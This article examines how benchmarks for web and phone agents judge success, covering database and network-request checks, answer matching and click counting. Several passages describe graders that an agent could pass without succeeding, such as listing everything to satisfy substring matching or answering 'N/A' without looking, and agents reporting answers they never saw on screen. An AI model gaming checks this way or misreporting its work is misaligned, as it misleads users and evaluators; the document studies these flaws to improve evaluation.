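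The original version of WebTailBench, a benchmark by Awadallah and colleagues, penalised agents that stopped at a page for customer details, even though they would have had to invent a name or an address to continue. The revised judge counts stopping as a success if the agent can't legitimately finish without information it doesn't have. During training, a separate check rejects any run in which the agent passes a critical point without approval.

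### Checking the records

A state check avoids many of these problems by looking for the order, message or setting itself. Different ways of doing this can give different verdicts on the same run.

**Querying a database.** AndroidWorld uses the Android Debug Bridge, which gives a computer access to a connected or emulated phone. In one task, the agent has to create a calendar event with a given title, description, time and duration. As in the text-message task, the script checks the app's database for a matching row, so it rejects a run in which the agent filled in the form but didn't tap Save. For settings, the script can read the system's value directly, such as whether Wi-Fi is on. Rawles and colleagues check for deleted rows as well as new ones, so a script can also confirm that the agent removed an event.

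Many Android apps store data in SQLite databases, which can keep recent changes in a separate log before moving them into the main file. A script that copies only the main file might therefore read an old version and reject a successful run. Checking only for the new event would also miss damage elsewhere, such as a text message the agent sent by accident.

Some AndroidWorld tasks average the results of two checks. One such task asks the agent to write a note and share its text by SMS. An agent that saves the note but never sends the message still gets half the points.

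**Reading the network requests.** When an agent submits a web form, the browser sends the server a request with the contents of the fields. WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, uses these requests to judge runs. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The browser records its requests and the server's responses during the run.
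2. The evaluator looks for requests to the expected address and ignores details that change from run to run, such as session numbers.
3. It compares the type of request, the submitted data and the response status with the expected values.

If a judge checks the requests the browser sent, an unsubmitted form fails because its request is missing. The check still works after a page redesign as long as the requests stay the same, and researchers can re-evaluate an old run without restarting the website.

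The abstract of *WebArena Verified* says the checks on such tasks verify the "backend state", meaning the state of the server, but a request shows only what the browser asked the server to do. The status code helps, but a website can return 200, the code for a successful response, with a page that reports an invalid postcode. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* has settings for the address, headers, submitted data and status, but not for the text of the response, so a check with only these settings could accept the rejected form.

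The evaluator can also miss what happened before or after the request. By default, it checks only the last request that matches the expected address and headers. If an agent submits a wrong order and then a correct one to the same address, the check may pass even though the shop now has both orders. The evaluator can instead be set to accept any matching request, but then an agent could submit the right setting, change it back and still pass. ServiceNow notes that the method also can't inspect the state of scripts in the browser. A filter that rearranges results already on the page may work without sending a request, which leaves the evaluator nothing to check.

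**Comparing the database before and after.** Awadallah and colleagues built six synthetic websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. Because they control the servers, their agents can send messages and make purchases without affecting anyone, and the judge can inspect everything that changed. The check has four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the database before the run.
2. It saves another copy after the agent stops.
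3. A program called sqldiff lists every row that the agent's run added, deleted or changed.
4. A language model compares this list with the task and decides whether it contains the intended change "and nothing else".

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting from two o'clock to three. If the agent saves the change, the list of changes contains the meeting with its new time. If the agent only typed the new time and never saved it, the meeting isn't on the list. If the agent also deleted another meeting, the list includes that deletion, even if the agent never mentioned it and no screenshot shows it.

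The comparison can also contain harmless changes. Opening an email may mark it as read, and logging in may update the time of the last visit. The model will reject good runs if it doesn't recognise these as side effects of normal use. The method also misses anything outside the database and any change that the agent reversed before the end. Some reversed changes might still matter a great deal to the user, such as publishing a private post for a minute.

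Awadallah and colleagues report that this judge makes fewer labelling errors than the Universal Verifier, the model judge they use on live websites. This is plausible because a list of changed rows is less ambiguous than a series of screenshots.

The table below applies the three checks to the task of ordering one box of cereal for a user. The results hold if the query searches only for a matching order, the request check searches only for the request that places that order, and the model reads the database changes correctly.

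| What happened | Database query | Request check | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped at the cart | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The agent placed the order | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The shop refused the order and stored nothing, but returned status 200 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| The agent placed the order, then cancelled it | Depends on whether it reads the order's status | Accept | Reject |
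| The agent placed the order and deleted a saved address | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The comparison works best here, but it needs access to the shop's whole database, which on a live website usually only the company running the site has. Requests are easier to get because the agent's own browser can record them. *WebRetriever* (2026) gives them to a model judge along with the history of web addresses and the last screenshot. The judge uses the requests to check steps such as "submit" and "apply", and the screenshot to check for a correct summary or confirmation. Using both could catch a refused order that a request check alone would accept, if the error message is still on the screen.

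A benchmark with its own websites can combine checks more freely. *LoWAgent* (2026) checks both the database records and the final page. It also checks for unintended changes when the task implies that the agent should change only one thing.

### Testing a check for missing steps

A simple way to test a state check is to stop a successful run just before its last required step. Pham-Dinh and colleagues did this with 183 human demonstrations in MiniWeb. They gave each grader the full demonstration, a shortened version and an empty run, for 549 cases. The grading scripts, which compare the run with the server's log of requests, were right in 98.9% of cases. A model judge that received the log and the screenshots was right in 98.2%.

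The scripts and the model judge both did worse on real agents. In a human audit of 120 runs, weighted to represent the full set, the scripts judged 88.9% of tasks correctly and the model judge 92.2%. Besides leaving out the last step, real agents may choose a wrong value, repeat an action or reach the goal by a route that the script's author didn't expect. The test with shortened runs is still worth doing, because a grader that fails it will almost certainly accept unsubmitted forms.

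MiniWeb's system for generating training data keeps a run only if the check fails at the start and passes at the end. Without the first condition, an agent asked to turn on a setting that was already on could pass by doing nothing.

### What to look for in screenshots

A judge with only screenshots can still insist on seeing something that normally appears only after the commit step.

| Task | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
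|---|---|---|
| Buy a product | The product in the cart, or a completed payment page | A confirmation page with an order number and the right product |
| Submit a form | Correct text in every field | A message that the site has received the form |
| Send an email | A compose window that has closed | The message in the Sent folder |
| Change a setting | The new value beside a Save button | The new value after leaving the page and opening it again |
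| Apply a filter | A ticked box in an open menu | The filter's name above a list of matching results |

A confirmation message is the easiest evidence to find, but the judge should read it closely, because "Added to your cart" and "Your order is complete" can both appear in a green box with a tick. Some messages disappear after a few seconds, so a successful run may have no screenshot of one. If the message doesn't identify the item, the judge needs earlier screenshots to check that the agent ordered the right one.

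An order number is better evidence because the shop normally creates it when it accepts the order. The judge should still check the order's date and contents, because an agent that opens the customer's order history might find an old order for the same cereal and report its number.

The strongest evidence that a change was submitted is usually the record itself, opened again after the action. If the agent leaves the settings page, returns and finds the new value, the value was probably saved. Reloading the page also tests this, although some websites restore unfinished forms from the browser's memory. For an order, the agent can open the order history and check that the new entry isn't marked as cancelled or awaiting payment.

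Most tasks don't require the agent to reopen the saved record, so a judge that always requires this will reject many good runs. Developers can reduce the problem by telling agents to open the record before they finish, though this adds a few steps. If the agent hasn't done so, a clear confirmation page should normally be enough evidence for a purchase, and a visible switch in the right position should be enough for a setting that takes effect at once.

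## Correct answers rejected for their format

Some tasks ask only for an answer and change nothing on the computer. The grader then has no changed file or new order to check, so it compares the agent's final message with a reference answer. A person can usually tell whether the two agree, but a script compares characters and may reject "5 km" because the reference is "5km".

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 23 WebArena runs that the benchmark had recorded as failures and concluded that the agent had succeeded in five. They blame WebArena's answer matching. In one of these five runs, the agent correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten about books, that recommended a single book.

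With only 23 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. The sample also contains no recorded successes, so we can't tell from it how often the matching accepts a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues found no false failures of this kind in 23 runs from AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web and also compares answers with a reference. So the problem may come more from how WebArena compares answers than from the use of references.

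### Three ways to compare two answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, define three functions for checking an answer:

- "exact_match" accepts only an answer identical to the reference. It suits questions with one standard answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations.
- "must_include" accepts any answer that contains the reference. If the user wants a customer's name and email address, the grader looks for both and ignores the rest of the message.
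- "fuzzy_match" asks a language model whether the two answers mean the same. It suits travel times, for example, because an agent might write "2h58min" as "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58".

The functions have spread beyond WebArena. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, uses all three, with GPT-4o as the language model.

One WebArena question has the reference answer "Acadia National Park". The table shows how each function, as Zhou and colleagues define it, would treat five possible answers.

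| Agent's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Required substring | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acadia National Park" | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "The park is Acadia National Park." | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "Acadia" | Yes | Reject | Reject | Probably accept |
| "Baxter State Park, not Acadia National Park" | No | Reject | Accept | Probably reject |
| A list of twelve parks, one of them Acadia National Park | No | Reject | Accept | Depends on its instructions |

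When the reference answer is right, exact match can err only by rejecting correct answers. It rejects a full sentence because of the extra words, and "Acadia" because of the missing ones. It can accept a wrong answer only if the reference is wrong. The developers of the web agent *Surfer 2* (2025) found 71 faulty tasks when they checked WebArena by hand. In one, the reference was "24 orders" but the true count was 21, so any function that used that reference would have rejected 21 and accepted 24.

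Checking for a required substring is more lenient, and most of its errors are false successes. If the reference is "12", the answer "112" passes because it contains "12". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that an agent could also pass by listing everything on the website. The function also doesn't check which value belongs to which label. If it looked for "2h58min" and "21min" in an answer about walking and driving times, it would accept an answer that swapped them. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge answers to that question.

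These false successes could affect many tasks. *Surfer 2* counts 176 WebArena tasks graded by whether the answer contains a required substring, and only 45 graded by exact match.

More specialised functions can help. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, has one function for numbers and one for ordered or unordered lists. Another, "must_exclude", lets a task's author name text that must not appear in the answer. An answer has to pass every function the task uses, so an author could require "Acadia National Park" and exclude "Baxter State Park", though nobody can foresee every wrong answer.

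A language model is the best judge of freely worded answers, but it has to read them carefully. *Establishing Best Practices* describes a WebArena question about the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8. The model must add these numbers and compare the total, 53, with the reference. A model that only checks whether the answer covers both parts of the trip would accept the wrong answer. A model can also reject a correct answer, for example by reading "2:58" as a time of day.

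*Surfer 2* replaced string matching with the majority verdict of five GPT-4.1 judges. Its developers put the error rate of language-model judges at 5–10%. If five judges each erred 10% of the time, independently, their majority would be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But five copies of one model, given the same answer and instructions, will often make the same mistake, so voting mainly reduces errors caused by random variation between calls.

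### The formats OpenAI taught its agent

If a grader expects "5km", the simplest way to avoid a false failure is to tell the agent to write distances in that format. OpenAI did this in January 2025 when it ran its computer-using agent on WebArena with a separate prompt for each website. OpenAI said the prompts were meant to supply missing knowledge about the websites and explain the expected response format.

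| Kind of answer | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Any text answer | Only the answer, as short as possible, inside triple backticks and after "Answer:" without a space |
| Distance | "5km" or "645m", with no space before the unit |
| Phone number | "8002428478", with no country calling code |
| Address | Landmark, street, district, city |
| Yes/no question | Include "yes" or "no" |
| Count of zero | "0", not "N/A" |
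| Impossible task | "N/A" |

The rules for distances, phone numbers, addresses and yes/no questions come from the prompt for the map website. The others appear in all five published WebArena prompts, along with a warning that an agent that ignores the format will get "no reward at all!!!"

Most of these rules make no difference to the user. Someone who asks how far a hotel is from the nearest supermarket can use "5 km" just as well as "5km". The rule about zero is different, because "N/A" could suggest that the agent could not count, when it counted and found nothing.

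Suppose an agent finds the right answer to 60 out of 100 questions, but words 12 of them in a way that the grader rejects. Its score is 48%. With format rules in the prompt, the grader might reject only two, and the score would rise to 58%. This score is more accurate because it is closer to the 60% of answers the agent found, but the agent is no better at using websites than before. An equally capable agent that ran without the rules would appear to be ten points worse.

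It seems fair to teach agents the answer format, as long as every agent in the comparison is taught the same one. No agent could work out from the question alone that a distance must be written without a space, which is a reason not to treat following unstated conventions as part of the test.

OpenAI's other hints are harder to defend as a way to correct for the grader. They tell the agent such things as where the shop keeps its reviews and that "main" often means the "master" branch on the code-hosting site. OpenAI says that "the step paper" inspired its prompts, probably meaning STeP, an earlier WebArena agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) criticises STeP for hard-coding ways to solve particular WebArena tasks, and mentions that several of the forum tasks involve going to a user's profile. OpenAI's forum prompt gives the address pattern for those profile pages. This is much milder than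 hard-coding the solution, because the agent still has to find the answer. But the score then reflects what OpenAI knew about the benchmark's websites as well as what the agent could work out, and the agent won't have such hints for the websites its users visit.

A developer could test the format rules and site hints separately by running the agent with neither, then with the format rules, then with both. If the score rises mainly when the format rules are added, the grader was rejecting correct answers. *Surfer 2*, whose developers wrote site prompts loosely modelled on OpenAI's, partly does this. It reports a score of 67.4% without the manual corrections to the tasks, though still with language models in place of string matching. Its developers also found that minor changes in prompt wording moved accuracy by 5–10%, so a gap of that size between two agents may come from their prompts.

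### How WebArena-Verified changed the comparison

WebArena-Verified states the required answer format in the task, so every agent receives the same rules. ServiceNow's researchers checked all 812 tasks and released the revised benchmark in December 2025. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has exactly one check on the agent's response. Tasks that change something or open a particular page usually also need a check on network requests, as described in the previous section.

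**A structured response.** The agent returns its answer in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* works through a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The response has four fields:

- "task_type" records whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page.
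- "status" records success or a particular kind of error.
- "retrieved_data" holds the answer, here a list of five months with their counts.
- "error_details" is for an explanation if the task failed.

The grader no longer has to find the answer in a sentence, so the problem with the full sentence about Acadia would not arise. The task type also prevents some false successes. The new grader fails an agent that opens the right page but never reports the information on it, whereas the original grader, according to ServiceNow, could pass that agent because it checked only the page.

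The evaluator converts values according to their data type before comparing them with the reference. In the example, the agent writes the months as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The evaluator changes these to "january", "february" and so on, changes the count 12 to 12.0, and then requires an exact match. It has similar rules for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. The result file shows the values before and after conversion, so a developer who doubts a verdict can see what the evaluator compared.

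**Status codes in place of "N/A".** Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the shop's website doesn't give. The original benchmark expected "N/A" or an equivalent, which an agent could write without looking. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised 77.78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones. Their success rates imply about 36 impossible tasks, so an agent that always answered "N/A" would have scored over 4%. Their best agent scored 14.41%.

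ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* replaces "N/A" with codes for different problems, such as missing information, a lack of permission or an action that the website does not allow, and the agent has to choose the right one. With five codes, a random guess would be right about one time in five. An agent could do better by always choosing the most common code, so the change reduces but does not eliminate the points an agent can earn without identifying the problem.

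A fixed answer format may also create new false failures. If a website hides the delete button from ordinary users, an agent could reasonably report either that it lacks permission or that the website doesn't allow the action, but the evaluator accepts only the expected code. Inconsistent field names can cause failures too. ServiceNow calls two fields "action" and "results" on one page, but "task_type" and "retrieved_data" on its welcome page. A developer who copies the wrong example could lose points for correct answers unless the evaluator accepts both versions.

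ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* shows tasks reworded to state the required answer format. For instance, a question about monthly orders now asks for a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field. Other questions had to ask for different information. One originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences, and now asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer.

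A script can check those titles exactly and give the same verdict every time. But the new task is easier to grade partly because the agent has less to do. It no longer has to decide which complaints matter, and the title "Disappointed" on a two-star review doesn't tell the user what was wrong. The change may be worthwhile for a benchmark, as long as nobody takes the score as evidence that the agent can summarise criticism.

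*WebArena Verified* reports that the changes reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested. This could mean that 11% of the false negatives disappeared, so 50 would become about 45, or that the rate fell by 11 percentage points, which would be a much larger improvement. The figure covers the whole revision, including corrected references and new checks on the websites' state, so better answer matching accounts for only part of it.

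The same abstract describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks that cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%. For the later release, ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* gives 258 tasks, which matches the sum of its counts for the individual websites. The *WebArena Verified* software package gives the same total. The 83% saving fits the smaller set, since 137 is about 17% of the full benchmark's 812 tasks. A set of 258 is about 32% and would save roughly 68% if every task cost the same. A score on the Hard subset is therefore ambiguous unless the version is stated.

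A paper may also use a benchmark's questions without using all of its evaluators. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified's questions and corrected references but keeps the original string matching, because some of the new evaluators don't work with its agent. The agents in that comparison get clearer questions, but the original string matching can still wrongly pass or fail their answers.

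### A procedure for normalizing answers

Normalization means rewriting two answers into one standard form before comparing them. The order of the steps matters, because an early step can destroy information that a later one needs. A sensible order is:

1. **Type.** Use the task to decide whether the answer is a name, a number, a date, a duration, a list or something else. The type determines which of the later steps apply.
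2. **Unicode and spaces.** Unicode is the standard that gives each character a number. It has two ways of storing "é", as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the grader should convert both to the same form. It should also remove spaces at the ends and reduce repeated spaces to one.
3. **Case.** Convert names and ordinary text to lower case. Leave units alone, because "MB" means megabytes and "Mb" megabits.
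4. **Units.** Separate the unit from the number and choose a common one, such as metres for distances.
5. **Number and date format.** Read "1,200" as 1200 and apply the unit conversion. Write every date as year, month and day.
6. **List order.** Sort the items in both lists, unless the user asked for a particular order.

The grader then compares the two results. Here are six pairs:

| Reference | Agent's answer | After normalization | Verdict |
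|---|---|---|---|
| "Acadia National Park" | " acadia  national park" | "acadia national park" for both | Accept |
| "645m" | "0.645 km" | 645 metres for both | Accept |
| "2h58min" | "2:58" | 178 minutes for both | Accept |
| "12" | "112" | 12 and 112 | Reject |
| "$1,200" | "€1200" | 1,200 dollars and 1,200 euros | Reject |
| "Ann, Ben" | "Ben, Ann" | A list of Ann and Ben for both | Accept if the order doesn't matter |

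The third pair shows why the type comes first. As a duration, "2:58" is 178 minutes, but as a time of day it is just before three o'clock. Judging the fifth pair correctly depends on keeping the currency. UK AISI's *Scorers*, which documents the graders in the institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a numeric comparison that removes commas and dollar, euro and pound signs. This is convenient if every answer is in dollars, but otherwise the comparison treats $1,200 and €1,200 as equal. It would also turn "1,5", the German way of writing one and a half, into 15.

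Other steps can also go too far. A stronger form of Unicode conversion replaces special characters with plain ones, which turns "5²" into "52". Sorting a list is harmless when someone asks which customers live in Boston, but it hides mistakes in the order when they ask for customers ranked by spending.

Dates can remain ambiguous after all six steps. "03/04/2026" is 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. A grader that accepts either reading will pass some wrong answers. If it accepts only one and the task doesn't specify which, it will reject some correct answers. The task should specify the order of day and month or require the month's name.

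Normalization also doesn't extract an answer from a sentence. "The park is Acadia National Park." still doesn't match "Acadia National Park" after both are converted to lower case. The agent has to return the answer in a separate field, or the grader needs another step to extract it. Rounding needs its own rule. If a map displays 645 metres and the agent reports 650, the task's author has to decide whether that is close enough.

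### When case and format should count

For some answers, the details that normalization removes are what the user needs.

- A password usually works only in its exact form, so "Summer26" and "summer26" are different answers.
- Linux treats "Report.txt" and "report.txt" as two files, while Windows normally treats them as one. A grader for file names therefore has to follow the operating system.
- In the programming language Python, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. If a grader reduces every run of spaces to one, it can make a broken program look identical to a working one.

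The instruction may also specify a format. In AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark by Rawles and colleagues, a question about the high-priority tasks in a to-do app requires the titles only, in a comma-separated list if there are several. Another question, about when the user will next meet a certain person, requires the month's name, the day, the year and the time on a 24-hour clock. An agent that answers "3 pm" has found the right time but has not done what the user asked.

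A grader that converts every date and time to a standard form would miss answers written in the wrong format. To catch them, it can check the agent's original text against the requested pattern before normalizing it to check the value. It should record the two results separately, because an agent that finds the wrong meeting needs a different fix from one that writes the time in the wrong format. Similarly, when a grader in UK AISI's software looks for an answer in a certain pattern and doesn't find one, it marks the answer as incorrect and records an invalid format as the reason.

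Whether a format error should fail the whole run depends on who will use the answer. A program that splits a list of titles at the commas can't use an answer that puts each title on a new line, but a person would hardly notice the difference. Because a benchmark task has no real user, it makes sense to enforce a format that the instruction states and to ignore one that appears only in the reference answer.

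Even a stated format can lead a grader to reject a correct answer. Suppose the answer must be a comma-separated list of task titles, and one title is "Buy milk, eggs and bread". A grader that splits the answer at every comma will find an extra title and may reject the answer. The grader could avoid this by splitting the expected answer in the same way, or the benchmark could ask for a structured list.

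### Right answers that the agent never looked up

An agent could open the map website, click around and then correctly answer "Acadia National Park" from its language model's training data. Exact match would accept this answer, and so would any other comparison with the reference, because the text is the same as if the agent had found it on the map.

*OSReward* counts a run as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the computer, even if the answer is correct. Sun and colleagues gave this rule to both their annotators and the model judges they tested, and they call it deliberately strict.

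Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, measure how often agents give answers without the evidence for them. Their benchmark has 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people wrote down what an agent must see to justify an answer, without prescribing a route. A request about a protection plan might require the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms, on whichever pages they appear. A model judge then works in three steps:

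1. It lists the evidence visible in the run's screenshots, including images and icons.
2. It links the required evidence and the claims in the agent's answer to items on this list.
3. It decides whether the agent saw everything required and whether the evidence supports the claims.

The judge also decides whether the answer appears to complete the task. Together these decisions give four labels. The last column shows the results for Gemini's computer-use agent, which had the highest success rate in the study.

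| Label | Answer appears to complete the task | Agent saw the required evidence | Evidence supports the claims | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48.6% |
| Claim-Ungrounded Success | Yes | Yes | No | 21.8% |
| Hallucinated Success | Yes | No | Either | 12.7% |
| Task Failure | No | Either | Either | 16.8% |

A judge that looked only at the answer would have given this agent a success rate of 83.2%. In one Hallucinated Success, an agent asked to recommend a course on the learning site Coursera stayed on the landing page, recommended Google Data Analytics and called it suitable for beginners. The advice may well be good, but the agent had not opened the course's page to check. In another run, an agent reported that the health website WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. That statement appeared nowhere on the screen, and the agent's search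 had returned only loosely related pages, such as one on "Diabetes Burnout".

"Success" in these labels means the answer looks complete, so a Hallucinated Success can also be factually wrong. The labels seem fairly reliable. The judge agreed with human annotators on 91.27% of 126 runs (a kappa of 0.864). Three people reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had labelled Hallucinated Success, and all three found required evidence missing in 25 of them. Some of the remaining errors begin in the first step. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's list left out the visual details, so the judge could not verify the claim.

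It's debatable whether a correct answer from memory should fail. The user gets the right park either way, and a park's name won't change by next week. But an agent's memory of a price or an opening time is unreliable, even if it happens to be right on the day of the test. Nam and colleagues chose mostly questions whose answers can change in this way, and they accept that their standard may be unfair to answers that combine evidence with common sense. The strict rule is also easier to defend in training, because an agent rewarded for a lucky guess has less reason to open the page next time.

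To apply the rule, a judge needs both the answer and the screenshots, including any early ones that show where the agent found the answer.

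## Actions repeated too many or too few times

Success in some tasks depends on how many times the agent performs an action. An extra click on a plus button adds another box of cereal to the order, while a second click on a delivery option that is already selected normally changes nothing. A judge therefore has to account for whether repeating an action changes the result.

| Kind of action | Example | After one click | After two | After three |
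|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Choosing express delivery | Express | Express | Express |
| Accumulating | A plus button beside a quantity of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Alternating | A Wi-Fi switch that starts off | On | Off | On |

Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Zooming, adding to a cart, sending a message and many editing commands are not idempotent, because their effects accumulate. In one OSWorld task, shown in the research organisation Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, the user asks the agent to duplicate the last two slides in a presentation. An agent that duplicates them twice adds four slides instead of two.

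A control's appearance doesn't always show whether repeating an action will have a further effect. A second click on "Add to cart" might raise the quantity in one shop and only open the cart in another. Typing can also either replace a field's contents or add to them. If a quantity field contains 1 and the agent types 5 without first selecting the old number, the field may end up with 15.

### Clicks issued, received and effective

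There are three ways to count an agent's clicks, and they can give different numbers:

- Clicks issued are the ones the agent's software sends. They appear in the action log.
- Clicks received are the ones that reach the intended control.
- Effective clicks are the ones that change the application's state.

A click can miss its target without the agent noticing. According to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), in a system without checks, the input goes to whichever window has focus, and the agent gets only an acknowledgement. The paper's proposed system reports a failure if it can't bring the right window to the front. But a success mark still shows only that the system carried out the click, which may not have done what the agent intended.

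Two tasks in *WebGames* (2025), a collection of challenges for web agents, show other ways the number of clicks an agent issues can differ from the number that count. In "Bullseye", the agent has to click a moving target three times. If it misses twice, it issues five clicks for three hits. In "Click³", it has to click three times before time runs out, so a late click could reach the page without counting.

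For a counter, the effective clicks determine the result:

final value = start + step × effective clicks

The value also has to stay within the control's limits. Raising a quantity from 1 to 5 in steps of 1 takes (5 − 1) / 1 = 4 effective clicks. An agent that mistakes the target value for the number of clicks will click five times and get 6.

| Clicks issued | What happened | Final quantity | Right verdict |
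|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All four took effect | 5 | Accept |
| 5 | All five took effect | 6 | Reject |
| 5 | The first came before the page had loaded | 5 | Accept |
| 5 | The shop allows at most five boxes, so the last had no effect | 5 | Accept |
| 6 | Five clicks on plus, then one on minus | 5 | Accept |

A judge that requires exactly four clicks in the log would wrongly reject the last three runs. A judge that expects five clicks, the same mistake the agent made, would accept the run that ended at 6. Checking the final quantity instead gives the right verdict for every run.

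A grader can also use the wrong limits for a control. AndroidWorld includes tasks to set the phone's brightness to its minimum. When Midscene, which makes interface automation software, ran the benchmark, it changed the check for these tasks to expect 0, Android's actual minimum, instead of 1. Under the old check, an agent that moved the slider all the way down could have failed.

An odd number of effective clicks on a toggle reverses its starting state, and an even number restores it. If Wi-Fi is off, three taps on its switch turn it on, just as one tap would. If Wi-Fi is already on, a single tap turns it off. AndroidWorld lists the task "Turn wifi on" twice, and the second version has "Verify" in its name, which suggests that the phone may already be in the requested state. In that case, an agent that taps the switch without checking its state will fail. Rawles and colleagues check both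 versions through the operating system, so the grader doesn't need to count taps.

Judges that rely on screenshots can misread a toggle's label. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), which presents a system for running GUI agents, includes a rule that a toggle's label should change after a click, for example from "Enable" to "Disable". On a button, "Disable" usually describes what the next click will do, so the feature is now on. A judge that mistakes the label for the current state would conclude that the feature is off.

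### A task that asks for five clicks

One AndroidWorld task does specify a number of clicks. The agent has to open a web page stored on the phone, "click the button 5 times", multiply the numbers that appear as it clicks, and type the result into a form. It can take at most 22 steps.

The check doesn't count the clicks. Rawles and colleagues list its method as reading the elements on the screen, and Midscene's notes show that it looks for the text "Success!". The right product is good but indirect evidence that the agent clicked five times. If one of the numbers were 1, an agent could overlook it and still get the right product.

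The company Droidrun published a log of its agent doing this task. In Droidrun's *Browser Multiply*, the run goes as follows:

1. The agent clicks the button five times.
2. It refreshes the page and clicks five more times.
3. It types 2250 into the form and submits it.
4. It goes back to the field and submits the form again. In its last message it gives the numbers as 9, 10, 9, 5 and 5 and their product as 20250, and reports that the page displayed "Success!".

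This log shows ten clicks, twice what the user asked for, but the refresh seems to have restarted the page, so only the last five matter. The log's only typing step contains the wrong product, and the step in which the agent typed the correction is missing. A judge that relied on the log could therefore wrongly reject this run because of the click count or the typed answer, while a screenshot of the success message would show that the run succeeded.

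*UI-S1* (2025), a paper on a method for training GUI agents, includes a failed run with the same five numbers. That agent remembered them all but also calculated 2250. A judge would be right to reject the run, but not because of the clicks.

An agent may not be able to click too often in this task. In Droidrun's log, the answer field replaces the button in the list of screen elements after the fifth click, which suggests that the page removes the button. An agent that clicked too few times would then have no form to fill in.

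The task would be much harder to judge if the button stayed in place and the page displayed no numbers. Suppose the user asks for exactly five clicks, the log contains five, and all the screenshots look the same. If the page ignored one click, only four counted and the run failed, but neither the log nor the screenshots would show this. The judge would need a record from the page itself.

Evil Tester's *Dynamic Buttons 03*, a practice page for people who write automated software tests, provides such a record. The page keeps replacing its buttons, so a tool may find a button and then click after the page has replaced it. The page displays a message for each click, and according to the instructions, testers should use these messages to check that they clicked each of the ten buttons exactly once.

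### Why judges miscount

A judge that counts steps can undercount clicks, because one step can contain several. The action format in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive judges, has a "num_clicks" field, so five clicks may take up one line of a log, and the judge would count them as one. It could also miscount a double-click on a plus button, which may raise the quantity by two.

Screenshots can also lag behind the application. If an agent clicks a plus button five times, starting from 1, the last screenshot may still show 5 when the quantity is about to become 6. A judge checking for 5 would then accept a wrong order. The agent may also mistake the delay for a failed click and click again. *VLAA-GUI* tells the agent to wait and look again if nothing visible has changed, instead of repeating the action immediately. *EchoPath* (2026), which describes a memory system for GUI agents,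 has a prompt that separates "pending" actions, where the screen is still settling, from "blocked" ones. The prompt lists an unchanged screen as a sign of a blocked action, but a slow page can also look unchanged for a moment.

If an action never changes the screen, the frames before and after it are identical, so a judge can't tell whether five clicks took effect or none did. A judge that receives only the last few screenshots, as in *OSReward*, may also miss the early clicks in a long series or a correction made partway through.

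Even a benchmark's own setup can lose keystrokes. In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. XLANG Lab explains that the setup first moves the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, at intervals of a hundredth of a second. This works only if LibreOffice Writer has finished loading and the cursor starts on the first line. If Writer misses three presses, the cursor stops on line six.

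The agent may then insert the picture at the cursor, as the user asked, and fail because the grader only accepts it on line nine. This false failure would be hard to diagnose, because the key presses come before the agent's run and so aren't in its log, and the cursor is a thin line that may not be visible in the first screenshot. XLANG Lab changed the setup to wait for the file to open before continuing. Checking the cursor's position before the agent starts would be more direct, because it would also catch presses lost for other reasons.

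### How well models notice repetition

Lù and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could detect repetition in the web runs of *AgentRewardBench*. They asked it whether the agent had gone through a cycle of actions that made no progress towards the goal, such as repeatedly clicking a disabled button. They gave the judge the record of the agent's steps and varied what it received about the state of the page.

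| Page information | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 92.3% | 18.5% |
| Accessibility tree | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| Both | 92.5% | 16.8% |
| Neither | 78.1% | 59.1% |

When given a screenshot, the judge found fewer than one in five of the runs with a loop. It found about three in five without page information, though more of the runs it flagged had no loop. This makes some sense, because a loop appears in the sequence of actions, and a screenshot of the final page shows little about how the agent got there. Lù and colleagues suggest that extra information can distract the judge.

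These figures measure loop detection, which is different from counting actions. An agent that raises a quantity from 1 to 6 instead of 5 makes progress with its first four clicks and then clicks once too often. It isn't stuck in a loop, so a judge could detect every loop in the benchmark and still accept this run.

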